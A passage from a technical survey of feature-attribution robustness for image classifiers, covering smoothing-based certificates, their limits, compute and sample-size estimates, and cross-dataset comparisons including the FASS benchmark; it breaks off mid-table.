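Anani and colleagues apply this argument to every pixel of an attribution map, using a procedure that Fischer and colleagues developed for segmentation, where a model assigns a class to each pixel. To turn an attribution map into a segmentation, they label the top K% of pixels 1 and the rest 0. They then compute this two-valued map for 100 noisy copies of the image, and each map counts as one vote on each pixel's label.

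A pixel gets a certified label if the true share of votes for that label exceeds a threshold $\tau$. If neither label passes, the procedure abstains and leaves the pixel grey. Every certified pixel gets the same radius, $R = \sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\tau)$. The default settings, $\sigma = 0.15$ and $\tau = 0.75$, give the radius of 0.10 calculated above.

Since 100 votes only estimate the true share, the procedure uses a significance test. It calculates the probability of a vote at least this one-sided if the true share were exactly $\tau$. This probability, the p-value, must be below a limit, 0.001 by default. The procedure uses a separate, smaller batch of noisy copies to choose which label to test, so that it does not choose and confirm the label with the same votes.

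Anani and colleagues certified 12 attribution methods on five ImageNet models: ResNet-18, Wide ResNet-50-2, ResNet-152, VGG-11 and the vision transformer ViT-B/16. They drew 100 validation images at random from those that ResNet-18 and VGG-11 classified with high confidence. For each method, they computed one map at the input pixels and another at the network's final spatial layer, then enlarged the second map to the size of the image.

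They scored robustness by the share of pixels with a certified label. To test whether the certified pixels were in the right place, they arranged four images of different classes in a two-by-two grid and explained one class. The localisation score is the share of pixels certified as important that lie in that class's image, so random placement scores 25%.

| Methods | Map at the input pixels | Map at the final layer |
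|---|---|---|
| RISE | Highest certification rate, good localisation | High on both |
| Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) | Second-highest certification rate, good localisation | Good localisation |
| Occlusion | Low certification rate, good localisation | High on both |
| Integrated Gradients, input times gradient | Almost no certified pixels | More certified pixels, good localisation |
| Plain gradients, Guided Backpropagation | Almost no certified pixels | Highest certification rates, random localisation |
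| Grad-CAM and its relatives | Low on both | Good on convolutional networks, poor on the transformer |

LRP passes the model's output backwards through the layers and divides it among the units by fixed rules that preserve the total. Anani and colleagues did not run it on the transformer. They conclude that RISE and LRP offer the best balance of robustness, localisation and faithfulness. Deleting the pixels certified as important at the input for these two methods also caused the steepest falls in the model's confidence.

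They credit RISE's result to its random masks, since Occlusion, which uses a fixed sliding mask, did much worse at the input. The coarseness of RISE's maps may also matter. RISE enlarges its masks from a six-by-six grid, so its maps have little fine detail for noise to reorder. Every method was also more robust at the final layer, where maps are coarse too, which is consistent with this explanation.

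The gradient results at the final layer are a real example of a constant picture that passes every robustness test. On the convolutional networks, both gradient methods produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image, so noise did not change the labels. Deleting the pixels they marked still sharply lowered the model's confidence. Anani and colleagues suspect that the grid-shaped holes disrupted the model. If so, the faithfulness test also failed to detect the problem, and only the localisation score revealed it.

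The certification rate also has a chance level that depends on K. If a method ranks the pixels at random for every noisy copy and K is 10%, each pixel gets the label 0 in 90% of the copies, which is above the threshold of 0.75. Given enough votes, the procedure would certify every pixel as unimportant, although the map is pure noise. This happens whenever K is below 25%. At K = 50%, the random method would get no certified pixels. For small K, the share of pixels certified as important is therefore more informative than the overall certification rate.

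All the results come from images that two of the models found easy. Certification rates on ordinary ImageNet images could well be lower.

### Why every method fell to zero

When Anani and colleagues raised the threshold to 0.95, the certification rate of every method fell to zero, even for the constant gradient maps, because 100 votes per pixel were too few. Even if all 100 copies agree on a pixel, the p-value is $0.95^{100}$, or about 0.006. This is six times the limit of 0.001, so no pixel could have been certified. Anani and colleagues acknowledge that this threshold needs more samples.

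Fischer and colleagues saw the same sudden drop when they segmented street scenes with 300 samples. Certified accuracy declined slowly up to a threshold of 0.92 and then collapsed. They used 500 samples for a threshold of 0.95.

A map of 224 by 224 pixels requires 50,176 tests, so at a limit of 0.001 each, about 50 pixels could pass by luck. Fischer and colleagues correct for this by keeping the chance of even one false certificate in the whole image below 0.001. The simplest correction divides the limit by the number of pixels, which gives 0.00000002 for each test. They prefer a variant that starts at this limit and relaxes it as pixels pass.

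At the default threshold of 0.75, the simple correction raises the number of votes a pixel needs from 89 to 96 out of 100. A pixel whose label would win 90% of the votes in the long run is well above the threshold for the radius of 0.10, but it would reach 96 votes only about 2% of the time. With the correction, even 100 unanimous votes are too few to certify a pixel at any threshold above about 0.84. A low certification rate may therefore reflect the number of samples as much as the attribution method.

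### How small the radius is

An ordinary L-infinity perturbation of 8/255 has an L2 norm of up to 12.2 on a 224 by 224 colour image, about 120 times the certified radius of 0.10. A perturbation with an L2 norm of 0.10 can change all 150,528 values by about a fifteenth of one brightness step each, or just ten of them by 8/255. The certificate therefore provides little information about the attacks in the previous section, which can change every value by 8/255.

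The radius grows only in proportion to the noise. At a threshold of 0.75, a radius of 12.2 requires $\sigma = 18$, while pixel values only run from 0 to 1. Anani and colleagues tested radii up to 0.22, and most methods certified fewer pixels as the radius grew. Raising the threshold helps little, since going from 0.75 to 0.95 increases the radius from 0.10 to 0.25, if there are enough votes.

### What the guarantee covers

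The certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the original map. At $\sigma = 0.15$, a typical noisy copy lies about 58 from the image in L2 distance, so the vote reflects how the model behaves on heavily degraded images. If a hospital certifies the vote for Integrated Gradients but shows its pathologists the ordinary Integrated Gradients map, the map they see has no guarantee.

An unsmoothed map can have an exact guarantee in one case, the gradient map of a ReLU network, which cannot change until the image reaches the border of its linear piece. Levine and colleagues describe a 2019 method by Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola that computes the distance to that border. For the two-pixel model from the previous section, whose logit is the larger of the two values, the border is the line $x_1 = x_2$, and the point (0.51, 0.50) is only 0.007 from it.

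The guarantee also covers only the majority vote, not which pixels are grey. Suppose a label gets 76% of the votes at a pixel and the threshold is 75%. After a perturbation just inside the radius, that label is sure to keep more than half of the votes, but perhaps only 51%, in which case the pixel turns grey if someone certifies the perturbed image afresh. Fischer and colleagues and Anani and colleagues both state that the output with abstentions stays the same at certified pixels, but they prove only that no certified pixel switches to the opposite label. The localisation score could therefore change within the radius, although Anani and colleagues describe it as fixed.

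The smoothing argument covers every perturbation within the radius, including any that change the predicted class, so in that respect it is stricter than a test on prediction-preserving pairs. Guaranteeing that the prediction stays the same requires a separate certificate for the classifier.

### Earlier bounds on the whole map

Before certifying individual pixels, researchers certified a single similarity score per image. Anani and colleagues object that one number cannot show which parts of a map are reliable, and that a few unstable pixels can lower the score. But a bound on top-k intersection, unlike a map of certified pixels, can be compared directly with attack results.

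Levine and colleagues produced the first such bound. Their smoothed map is also a vote. Each noisy copy gives its highest-scored pixels a 1 and the rest a 0, and a pixel's smoothed score is its average. They then compare scores within the map to prove that some pixels cannot overtake others. Suppose they prove that no pixel ranked 120th or lower can overtake one ranked 80th or higher. Then at least 80 of the original top 100 pixels must stay in the top 100 after a perturbation. If fewer stayed, at least one of the first 80 would have dropped out, and at least 21 other pixels would have entered. Only 20 pixels rank from 101st to 120th, so at least one of those entering would have ranked 121st or lower and overtaken a pixel from the first 80, which the proof rules out.

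In general, at least $i$ of the top $k$ pixels survive any perturbation up to $\rho$ if

$$\Phi\!\left(\Phi^{-1}(s_i) - \frac{2\rho}{\sigma}\right) \ge s_{2k-i}$$

where $s_i$ is the $i$-th highest smoothed score. The 2 is there because one score may fall while the other rises. With $\sigma = 0.2$, $\rho = 0.03$ and a score of 0.60 for the 80th pixel, the 120th pixel may have at most 0.48.

Sampling error widens the required gap between scores. SmoothGrad usually averages 50 noisy copies. With 50, each score in an ImageNet map has a margin of error of ±0.395 if all 150,528 margins are to hold at once with 95% confidence. Two scores would then have to differ by at least 0.79 on a scale from 0 to 1. Levine and colleagues used 8,192 copies, which reduced the margin to ±0.031. With that margin, the 120th pixel in the example above can have a score of at most 0.42.

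Even with that many copies, ordinary SmoothGrad got practically no guarantee. Only the versions that used zeros and ones, or clipped the highest scores, gave useful bounds. The experiment covered 64 ImageNet images at a radius of 0.03, which is slightly less than 8/255, so the certificate does not cover changing even a single colour value by 8/255.

Wang and Kong (2023), in *A Practical Upper Bound for the Worst-Case Attribution Deviations*, took a route without smoothing. They treat the map as a linear function near the image, which gives

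$$\|g(x+\delta) - g(x)\|_2 \le \xi_{\max}\,\epsilon$$

for every perturbation with an L2 norm of at most $\epsilon$. Here $\xi_{\max}$ is the largest singular value of the matrix of the map's derivatives, which is the greatest factor by which that matrix can stretch a perturbation.

The bound is reliable only where the linear approximation is accurate. For the two-pixel ReLU model, the formula gives a bound of zero, although a tiny perturbation can flip the map. Wang and Kong avoid this by replacing ReLU with softplus, so their result applies to the softplus network rather than the original ReLU network. Their bounds held for more than 10 million attacked images, which is encouraging evidence but not a proof. For an L-infinity budget, the simplest version of the bound also grows by a factor of $\sqrt{d}$, which is 55 on CIFAR-10 and 388 on an ImageNet crop, so they derive a tighter version.

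Wang and Kong returned to smoothing in *Certified ℓ2 Attribution Robustness via Uniformly Smoothed Attributions* (2024), which averages the map over points drawn uniformly from a ball of radius $r$ around the image. A perturbation shifts the ball, and only the parts where the old and new balls do not overlap can change the average. If no single map is longer than $M$, the average can change by at most some length $a$. They derive a minimum cosine similarity of $c/\sqrt{c^2 + a^2}$, where $c$ is the length of the smoothed map.

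The last step of the proof is wrong because it assumes that the most harmful change is perpendicular to the map. A change that also shortens the map can turn it further. For the map (1, 0) and a change of length 0.8, the formula gives a minimum cosine of 0.78. But the change (−0.64, 0.48), which has length 0.8, produces the map (0.36, 0.48), whose cosine with the original is 0.6. The correct minimum is $\sqrt{1 - a^2/c^2}$ when $a$ is smaller than $c$. Otherwise there is no useful guarantee, because the change could cancel the map completely.

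This affects the published numbers, because a bound below 0.71 in the original formula means that $a$ is larger than $c$. All the cosine bounds that Wang and Kong report for MNIST and ImageNet are below 0.71, and the ImageNet bounds range from 0.17 to 0.30. The ImageNet bounds are so low because, in 150,528 dimensions, two balls of radius 3.5 whose centres are 0.5 apart share practically no volume, so the argument cannot rule out a complete change in the average. In their MNIST test, none of the 200,000 attacked images per setting fell below the bound, which shows that a failed attack is little evidence that a proof is correct.

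### Whether the prediction survives when features are added

Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, offer a guarantee about the model's prediction rather than about the map. They divide a 224 by 224 image into 196 patches, keep the 49 with the highest attribution scores and mask the rest. Then they uncover a few more patches and check whether the prediction stays the same. In one example, a vision transformer recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches LIME had selected, but predicted a coral reef after three more were uncovered.

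An explanation has hard stability at radius $r$ if no addition of up to $r$ patches changes the prediction. Checking this directly soon becomes expensive, since there are already about 530,000 ways to add up to three patches to the 49. Jin and colleagues therefore introduce soft stability, which is the share of these additions that leave the prediction unchanged. A tester can estimate it from random additions. To be within $\varepsilon$ of the true share with probability $1 - \delta$, the number of samples has to be at least

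$$N = \frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2\varepsilon^2}$$

With $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$, this gives 150 samples, regardless of the image size or the number of patches the tester adds.

Jin and colleagues also describe a certificate for hard stability, which the tester can issue if all sampled additions keep the prediction. Despite its name, the certificate doesn't rule out additions that change the prediction. If all 150 samples keep it, the tester can be 90% confident that at most 1.5% of additions change it. For additions of up to three patches, that still allows about 8,000 that do, and an adversary needs only one. Jin and colleagues acknowledge that their guarantees are statistical and may not be enough in some high-stakes settings.

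An earlier method by Xue, Alur and Wong rules out every harmful addition, but only for a smoothed classifier, which averages a model's predictions over copies of the image in which each patch is kept with probability $\lambda$. If its two highest class probabilities are $p_1$ and $p_2$, adding up to $(p_1 - p_2)/(2\lambda)$ patches cannot change the prediction. With $\lambda = 0.25$, probabilities of 0.90 and 0.05 give 1.7, so the guarantee covers one patch. Even probabilities of 1 and 0 would extend it to only two. A smaller $\lambda$ extends the guarantee further but leaves so little of each image that accuracy falls.

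Jin and colleagues tested their sampling method on 2,000 ImageNet images with a vision transformer and two ResNets. LIME and SHAP selected the most stable sets of patches. Integrated Gradients and another gradient-based method came next, and all four beat a random selection. The estimates remained informative with up to 100 patches added, far more than the older method could handle. On a language model, the differences between attribution methods were much less clear. Mild smoothing, with $\lambda$ of at least 0.5, often made predictions more stable with a small loss of accuracy, especially on the ResNets.

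These results do not rank methods by attribution robustness, because the test computes each map once and never perturbs the original image. A method could do well even if its maps changed completely under slight noise. The test also compares the model's predictions, as patches are added, with its prediction for the masked image rather than the full one. If the model classified the initial 49 patches as a coral reef and kept that prediction as more patches appeared, the explanation of the turtle photograph would count as perfectly stable.

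## Estimating the cost and choosing the number of images

An attack that takes half a minute per image takes more than two weeks on the whole ImageNet validation set. Most questions can be answered with fewer images, and a few hundred are often enough to tell two attribution methods apart.

### The cost formula

The number of model passes in an attribution attack is

$$\text{passes} = N \times R \times S \times m$$

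where $N$ is the number of images, $R$ the number of times the search runs on each image, $S$ the number of steps per run and $m$ the number of model passes needed to compute one map. For a plain gradient $m$ is 1, and for 50-step Integrated Gradients it is 50. Dividing the total by the number of passes per second gives the running time. Each additional perturbation budget, attack, attribution method or model adds another full set of passes.

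These passes are slower than ordinary predictions. Attacking a gradient-based map requires a forward pass through the network, a backward pass to get the gradient, and another backward pass through both of those computations to find how the map responds to each pixel.

A search with 3 runs of 100 steps against 50-step Integrated Gradients needs 3 × 100 × 50 = 15,000 passes per image. If one graphics processor (GPU) runs 500 passes a second on a ResNet-50, 1,000 ImageNet images take 8.3 hours, and all 50,000 validation images take 417 hours, or about 17 days.

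The rate of 500 is an assumption. The actual rate depends on the GPU, model, batch size and numerical precision, so the safest estimate comes from timing the complete attack on ten or twenty images and scaling up.

On CIFAR-10, a small network might run 20 times as fast, at 10,000 passes a second. The same attack would then take 25 minutes for 1,000 images and 4.2 hours for the whole test set of 10,000. This advantage disappears if the tester enlarges the images to 224 by 224 pixels to suit an ImageNet architecture, as Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar did. At 500 passes a second, attacking the whole test set would take 83 hours.

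The formula also shows how published tests use compute. Ghorbani and colleagues used 512 images, 300 steps and 100-step Integrated Gradients, which is 15.4 million passes per attack, about the same as the 1,000-image example. Wang and colleagues used only 50 steps and 50-step Integrated Gradients, but they ran two attacks at four budgets each, which is 20,000 passes per image, or 11 hours for their 1,000 ImageNet images at the assumed rate. The same tests on plain gradient maps would take 13 minutes.

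### Memory

Memory use depends on how many passes the program holds in memory at once, not on the total number. An attack on Integrated Gradients can easily run out of memory because a simple program keeps the intermediate results of all 50 passes until it has differentiated the finished attribution map. If each pass needs 0.5 GB, one image needs 25 GB.

Processing the 50 points in small batches avoids this:

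1. Compute the map batch by batch, keeping only the running total.
2. Compute $v$, the derivative of the attack's objective with respect to each score in the map.
3. Go through the points again. For each batch, multiply its contribution to the map by $v$, sum the result, differentiate it with respect to the image, and add this to the total.

The result is the same because the map is a sum of contributions from each point. With batches of ten, the example needs 5 GB instead of 25 GB. This requires one extra ordinary gradient computation per point.

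### Certification and gradient-free searches

A certificate based on randomised smoothing needs no search, but it needs a map for every noisy copy of the image. Anani and colleagues used 100 noisy copies and, for RISE, 6,000 masks per map, which gives 600,000 forward passes per image. These passes take less compute than those of an attack, so the table uses a rate of 2,000 a second on ImageNet and again 20 times as many on CIFAR-10.

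| Test | Passes per image | Passes per second | 1,000 images | Whole set |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack on Integrated Gradients, ImageNet | 15,000 | 500 | 8.3 hours | 417 hours |
| Attack on Integrated Gradients, CIFAR-10 | 15,000 | 10,000 | 25 minutes | 4.2 hours |
| Certification of RISE, ImageNet | 600,000 | 2,000 | 83 hours | 4,167 hours |
| Certification of RISE, CIFAR-10 | 600,000 | 40,000 | 4.2 hours | 42 hours |

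Certifying RISE on the full ImageNet validation set would occupy one GPU for almost six months. Most of this time goes to computing the RISE maps rather than to certification. Occlusion, with the 16-pixel window and 8-pixel stride that Anani and colleagues used, needs 27 × 27 = 729 masked images per map, about an eighth as many as RISE. A plain gradient needs one pass per noisy copy, so 100 copies take a fraction of a second.

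A tester can also reuse the same 100 maps for every K (the share of pixels labelled important) and every voting threshold. Only a new noise level requires new maps.

The genetic search by Huang and colleagues computes 500,000 maps per image. If a GPU computes 1,000 gradients a second at ImageNet size, the search takes 8 minutes per image for gradients multiplied by the input and 7 hours for 50-step Integrated Gradients. Searching 100 images with Integrated Gradients would take 29 days. Huang and colleagues tested only smaller images.

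The computation needed for the other procedure, subset simulation, is easy to underestimate. Each new sample is the end point of a chain of random moves, 250 by default, and the program must compute a map after every move to decide whether to accept it. The 15,000 samples in the MNIST example therefore need about 3 million maps. Plain random sampling needs 11 million, so the saving is roughly fourfold, not the 750-fold you would get by comparing only the numbers of samples. The saving is still enormous for much rarer events, as on CelebA, where random sampling would have needed about 900 trillion samples. When about 45% of nearby images have misleading maps, as in one CIFAR-10 test, both procedures need 2,500 samples, and plain sampling is the simpler choice.

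### Reported costs

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar describe in unusual detail what a large test required. Their suite covers CIFAR-10, ImageNet and COCO with four architectures. It runs no search, so each image needs only six attribution maps, one for the original and one for each of five perturbations.

| Attribution method | GPU-hours |
|---|---|
| LIME | About 100–120 |
| Gradient SHAP | About 48 |
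| Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM together | Under 30 |

They also report that LIME took about 70% of the total running time. The hours in the table match that share only if Integrated Gradients and Grad-CAM took almost none of their 30 hours, so the figures are best treated as rough estimates. Gradient SHAP used the most memory, 38.2 GB on a 40 GB GPU. The work used fewer than 200 GPU-hours but took several months because of session limits and interruptions on Google Colab. Saving results after every batch of images would be sensible on any such service.

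Some of this computation may have been avoidable. Checking the prediction takes one forward pass, so a program can do that first and compute maps only for the pairs that keep their class. On ImageNet, the suite's ResNet-50 kept its prediction for 58.8% of rotated images, 70.1% of noisy ones and less than 0.1% of those perturbed in other ways. The average image therefore needs about 1.3 perturbed maps instead of five, and the results stay the same.

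Studies that compare training methods also need time to train the models. On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues found that adversarial training, which trains the model on images perturbed to raise its error, took 0.24 hours per pass through the training data. A method that directly stabilises Integrated Gradients took 0.44 hours per pass, or 22 hours for its default 50 passes. That is more than five times the 4.2 hours that the example attack takes on the whole test set.

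### How precisely a sample measures the average

The average score over a random sample of images differs by chance from the average over the whole dataset. If the scores have standard deviation $s$, the standard error of the average over $n$ images is $s/\sqrt{n}$. About 95% of random samples give an average within 1.96 standard errors of the dataset average. The table applies this to published ImageNet tests, assuming a similarity score with a standard deviation of 0.2.

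| Test | Images | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Yeh and colleagues, max-sensitivity | 50 | ±0.055 |
| Levine and colleagues, certified top-k intersection | 64 | ±0.049 |
| Anani and colleagues, certified pixels | 100 | ±0.039 |
| Wang and colleagues, transferred perturbations | 200 | ±0.028 |
| Kamath and colleagues, random noise | About 500 | ±0.018 |
| Ghorbani and colleagues, attacks | 512 | ±0.017 |
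| Wang and colleagues, direct attacks | 1,000 | ±0.012 |
| Jin and colleagues, stability of predictions | 2,000 | ±0.009 |

The studies use different metrics, so the margins show only the effect of sample size. Anani and colleagues say they used 100 images because of the computation sampling requires. Halving the margin takes four times as many images, and going from 1,000 images to all 50,000 narrows it only from ±0.012 to ±0.002. A small dataset also limits how narrow the margin can get. The flower dataset used by Kamath and colleagues has only 136 test images, eight for each of 17 classes, so the margin is ±0.034 even with every image included.

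This margin covers only the choice of images. If the claim is about a training method rather than one trained model, the result also varies between training runs, and using more images doesn't reduce that variation. Wang and colleagues examined it by training 11 copies of a CIFAR-10 model with the same settings. Results from attribution methods that draw random samples also vary with the random seed.

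### Comparing two methods on the same images

Some images have fragile maps under almost every attribution method. If a tester runs two methods on the same images and subtracts the scores image by image, much of this shared variation cancels out. For two methods whose scores both have a standard deviation of $s$ and a correlation of $r$ across images, the differences have a standard deviation of

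$$s_d = s\sqrt{2(1-r)}$$

With $s = 0.2$ and $r = 0.72$, this is 0.15. The number of images needed to detect an average difference of $\Delta$ is then

$$n = \frac{(1.96 + 0.84)^2\, s_d^2}{\Delta^2}$$

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. Detecting a difference of 0.02 requires 7.84 × 0.0225 / 0.0004, or about 440 images. With separate random images for each method, the tester would need about 1,570 per method. At the assumed rate, the example attack takes 3.7 hours on 440 ImageNet images.

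A pilot test on 50 images gives a usable estimate of $s_d$. The number of images needed also depends on how many comparisons the study will make. Twelve attribution methods form 66 pairs, so at a 5% false-alarm rate about three pairs would appear to differ even if all the methods were equally robust. Dividing the 5% by 66 corrects for this and raises the required number of images from 440 to about 1,000.

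The calculation gives the number of image pairs needed after the prediction filter. An attack can always return a pair that passes the filter, but some pairs made with random noise or ordinary image changes fail it. At the retention rates that Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar report for rotated ImageNet images, getting 440 pairs takes about 750 images with the ResNet-50 and 1,230 with the vision transformer. At a rate below 0.1%, the full CIFAR-10 test set would yield fewer than ten pairs. Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar mark scores at such low rates as unreliable but include them in the averages in their main results.

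Myana and colleagues show the mean and spread of their stability scores, plotting both the full range and the range of the middle half of the images. The middle-half range for their method never overlaps with that of a competing method, which they take as confirmation that the improvement is meaningful. This is good evidence of a large difference, but overlap would not have been evidence against an improvement. If one method scores 0.02 higher on every image, but scores vary by 0.2 between images, the two ranges still overlap almost completely. A plot of the difference between the methods on each image would show the improvement clearly.

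### Choosing images by class

A random sample of 1,000 ImageNet images misses about 360 of the 1,000 classes. Drawing one image at random from each class covers them all with the same number of images. It also makes the average more precise, because the sample cannot overrepresent classes with unusually stable maps. If differences between classes account for a quarter of the variance, the standard error falls by 13%. Two images per class are better if there is enough compute, because the tester can then measure the variation within classes.

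Taking many images from a few classes has the opposite effect. Suppose a tester draws 44 images from each of ten ImageNet classes, and differences between classes make up a tenth of the variance. For a claim about all 1,000 classes, the variance of the average grows by a factor of

$$1 + (44 - 1)\times 0.1 = 5.3$$

so the 440 images are worth only about 83 independently chosen ones. On CIFAR-10, the same sample has no such problem, because the ten classes are the whole dataset.

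### The worst image in a sample

The lowest similarity in a sample varies much more from one sample to another than the average does. If the maps of 1% of images collapse under attack, a random sample of 100 has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Two testers using different samples could therefore report minimums of 0.05 and 0.40 for the same method. The minimum also tends to fall as the sample grows, so a minimum over 100 images is not comparable with one over 1,000.

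It is better to report a low percentile, or the share of images below a fixed threshold, but even these need a fair number of images. With 100 images, the 95% confidence interval for the tenth percentile runs from about the 5th-lowest score to the 17th-lowest. If none of $n$ images falls below the threshold, the true share could still be as high as $3/n$ at 95% confidence, which is 3% for 100 images and 0.3% for 1,000.

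### Saving compute

**Imagenette**, a ten-class subset of ImageNet, is practical for comparing training methods because it has about 9,500 training images instead of 1.3 million. Attacking a given image still takes as much compute as on ImageNet, since the images are just as large. Because the ten classes are easy to distinguish, a model has fewer close alternatives to its prediction. An attacker may then be able to change the image more before the predicted class changes, which could make attribution maps look more fragile than on ImageNet.

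Searching with 10-step instead of 50-step Integrated Gradients cuts the example's running time from 8.3 hours to 1.7. The training method that stabilises Integrated Gradients similarly uses 5 points in place of 50. However, the search may exploit errors in the coarse approximation and find an image whose 10-step map changes a lot while the accurate map barely changes. Scoring that image with the accurate map would wrongly make the method look robust, while scoring it with 10 steps would make the method look fragile. The final maps should therefore use at least 50 steps, which adds little computing time because only the original and the chosen image need them. The tester can also run the 50-step search on a few dozen images to see how much larger a change it finds.

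If the tester wants to measure the share of images whose similarity falls below 0.3, a quick search can screen the images before the full search. An image that fails the quick search needs no further work, because a longer search could not undo the failure. Suppose a single run of 20 steps, or 1,000 passes per image, pushes 600 of 1,000 images below the threshold. Running the full search on only the other 400 reduces the total from 15 million passes to 7 million, without introducing bias relative to running the full search on every image.

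The same procedure would give a biased estimate of the average similarity, because it stops early on the most fragile images and leaves their scores too high. The tester can instead screen all 1,000 images and run the full search on a random 200. If the screen gives an average of 0.50 and the full search lowers the 200 scores by 0.12 on average, the estimate for all the images is 0.38. If the standard deviation is 0.2 for the scores and 0.1 for the reductions, this estimate is as precise as one from a full search on 500 images, but takes 4 million passes instead of 7.5 million.

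**Transferred perturbations.** Finding a perturbation on a plain gradient map and then applying it to Integrated Gradients cuts the compute for each search step by a factor of 50. The results of Wang and colleagues on a ResNet-50 suggest that these perturbations do nearly as much damage as ones found directly on Integrated Gradients. The table shows the area under the curve of cosine distance between the original and new maps, for budgets from 2 to 16 on the 0–255 scale. Higher values mean more damage. Uniform Gradient is like SmoothGrad but uses uniform instead of Gaussian noise.

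| Map | Direct top-k attack | Direct attack towards a target map | Transferred mass-centre attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated Gradients | 0.76 | 0.76 | 0.79 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Uniform Gradient | 0.41 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

The transferred perturbations did about as much damage as the direct attacks, with a fiftieth of the search computation. The comparison is inexact because the attacks have different objectives and the transfer test used 200 images instead of 1,000. Also, the source map was the gradient multiplied by the input, which resembles Integrated Gradients with a black baseline more closely than a plain gradient does.

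The close match may also mean that 50 steps were too few for the direct attacks, in which case all three columns understate the worst case. A transferred attack takes very little compute and can show that a map is fragile, but if it fails, the tester still needs to run a direct search.

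## Comparing scores across datasets

Ghorbani and colleagues attacked attribution maps on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, and the CIFAR-10 maps changed less. The two tests used different networks and compared different shares of the pixels (the top 100 of 1,024 on CIFAR-10 and the top 1,000 of about 50,000 on ImageNet), and either difference could have affected the scores.

### What changes besides difficulty

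The network usually changes along with the images. The tests in *Evaluating Feature Attribution Methods in the Image Domain* (2022) cover 14 attribution methods and eight datasets, with a different network for each image size:

| Image size | Datasets | Network |
|---|---|---|
| 28 × 28, grey | MNIST, Fashion-MNIST | Small convolutional network |
| 32 × 32, colour | CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, SVHN | ResNet-20 |
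| 224 × 224, colour | ImageNet, Caltech-256, Places-365 | ResNet-18 |

When CIFAR-10 and ImageNet are tested with different networks, a gap between their scores could come from the images or from the network. A gap between CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, is easier to interpret because the image size and architecture stay the same. Accuracy is also hard to match between CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. The CIFAR-10 network classifies at least 90% of test images correctly, while the ImageNet figure of 89% is top-5 accuracy, which counts an image as correct if the right class is among the network's five highest-scoring classes.

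Enlarging CIFAR-10 images to 224 by 224 pixels lets one architecture handle both datasets, but the enlarged images are still unlike ImageNet photographs. Each original pixel becomes a block of 49 pixels, and the image has no detail finer than those blocks. The effect of noise also depends on whether a tester adds it before or after enlarging. Noise with a standard deviation of 0.15 shifts each block by about 0.15 if it is added before enlarging. If it is added afterward, it largely averages out within each block and shifts the block's mean by only about 0.02 (0.15/7).

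The map of an enlarged image has 49 times as many scores but hardly more information. A tester can avoid this by treating the enlargement as the network's first layer. Bilinear enlargement is a linear operation, $u = Bx$, so the chain rule gives the gradient at the original pixels:

$$\nabla_x F_c = B^\top \nabla_u F_c$$

The result is a map with 1,024 pixels, whatever size the network needs.

The number of classes affects how easily a prediction changes. If the logits of the wrong classes behave like independent draws from a normal distribution, the highest of them lies on average 1.49 standard deviations above their mean with 10 classes and 3.24 above it with 1,000. The correct logit therefore has to be 1.75 standard deviations higher with 1,000 classes to keep the same average lead over the highest wrong logit.

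A small lead removes more pairs from a test with noise or compression, while in an attack it rules out more perturbations and so may make the maps look more robust. To see whether two datasets differ in this way, a tester can estimate how far each image is from the nearest change of class. For a rival class $j$, the L2 distance is roughly

$$r \approx \frac{F_c(x) - F_j(x)}{\|\nabla F_c(x) - \nabla F_j(x)\|_2}$$

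If the top class's logit leads the runner-up's by 4, and the difference between the two logits' gradients has length 8, the estimated distance to the decision boundary is 4/8 = 0.5. If the typical distance is 0.5 on one dataset and 2 on another, the same perturbation budget is four times as large relative to that distance on the first dataset, so the scores are not directly comparable.

Object size affects how much two attribution maps overlap by chance, because important pixels tend to lie on the object. Suppose the top $k$ pixels of two unrelated maps are scattered at random within an object that fills a share $a$ of an $n$-pixel image. On average, the maps share a fraction $k/(an)$ of those pixels, compared with $k/n$ if the pixels were scattered over the whole image. For the top 2% of pixels and an object that fills a quarter of the image, the expected overlap is 8% instead of 2%. Chance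 overlap therefore needs to be measured separately for each dataset.

### The Feature Attribution Stability Suite

Subramaniakuppusamy and Gajjar put three datasets through one procedure in their Feature Attribution Stability Suite (FASS), published in April 2026. They used 10,000 images from CIFAR-10, 40,000 from ImageNet and up to 30,000 from COCO. The suite combines the three datasets with:

- four attribution methods: Integrated Gradients, Grad-CAM, LIME and Gradient SHAP, a sampling-based relative of Integrated Gradients
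- four architectures: ResNet-50, DenseNet-121, ConvNeXt-Tiny (a newer convolutional network) and the vision transformer ViT-B/16
- five perturbations: rotation, a shift, increased brightness, Gaussian noise and JPEG compression.

That makes 240 conditions. In each one, the suite scores only the prediction-preserving pairs, and the composite score is the average of three similarity metrics:

$$\mathrm{FASS} = \frac{1}{3}\left(\mathrm{SSIM} + \frac{\rho + 1}{2} + J_{100}\right)$$

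Here $\rho$ is Spearman's rank correlation, and $J_{100}$ is the Jaccard overlap of the 100 highest scores. The table shows the main results, averaged over architectures and perturbations. The raw correlations are new calculations, made by reversing the rescaling in the formula.

| Dataset | Method | SSIM | Rescaled correlation | Raw correlation | Jaccard | FASS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | Integrated Gradients | 0.706 | 0.603 | 0.21 | 0.060 | 0.457 |
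| | Gradient SHAP | 0.681 | 0.570 | 0.14 | 0.037 | 0.429 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.885 | 0.966 | 0.93 | 0.314 | 0.722 |
| | LIME | 0.342 | 0.582 | 0.16 | 0.072 | 0.332 |
| CIFAR-10 | Integrated Gradients | 0.799 | 0.700 | 0.40 | 0.121 | 0.540 |
| | Gradient SHAP | 0.762 | 0.643 | 0.29 | 0.078 | 0.494 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.830 | 0.899 | 0.80 | 0.423 | 0.717 |
| | LIME | 0.363 | 0.625 | 0.25 | 0.131 | 0.368 |
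| COCO | Integrated Gradients | 0.703 | 0.579 | 0.16 | 0.051 | 0.444 |
| | Gradient SHAP | 0.690 | 0.555 | 0.11 | 0.031 | 0.426 |
| | Grad-CAM | 0.810 | 0.881 | 0.76 | 0.321 | 0.671 |
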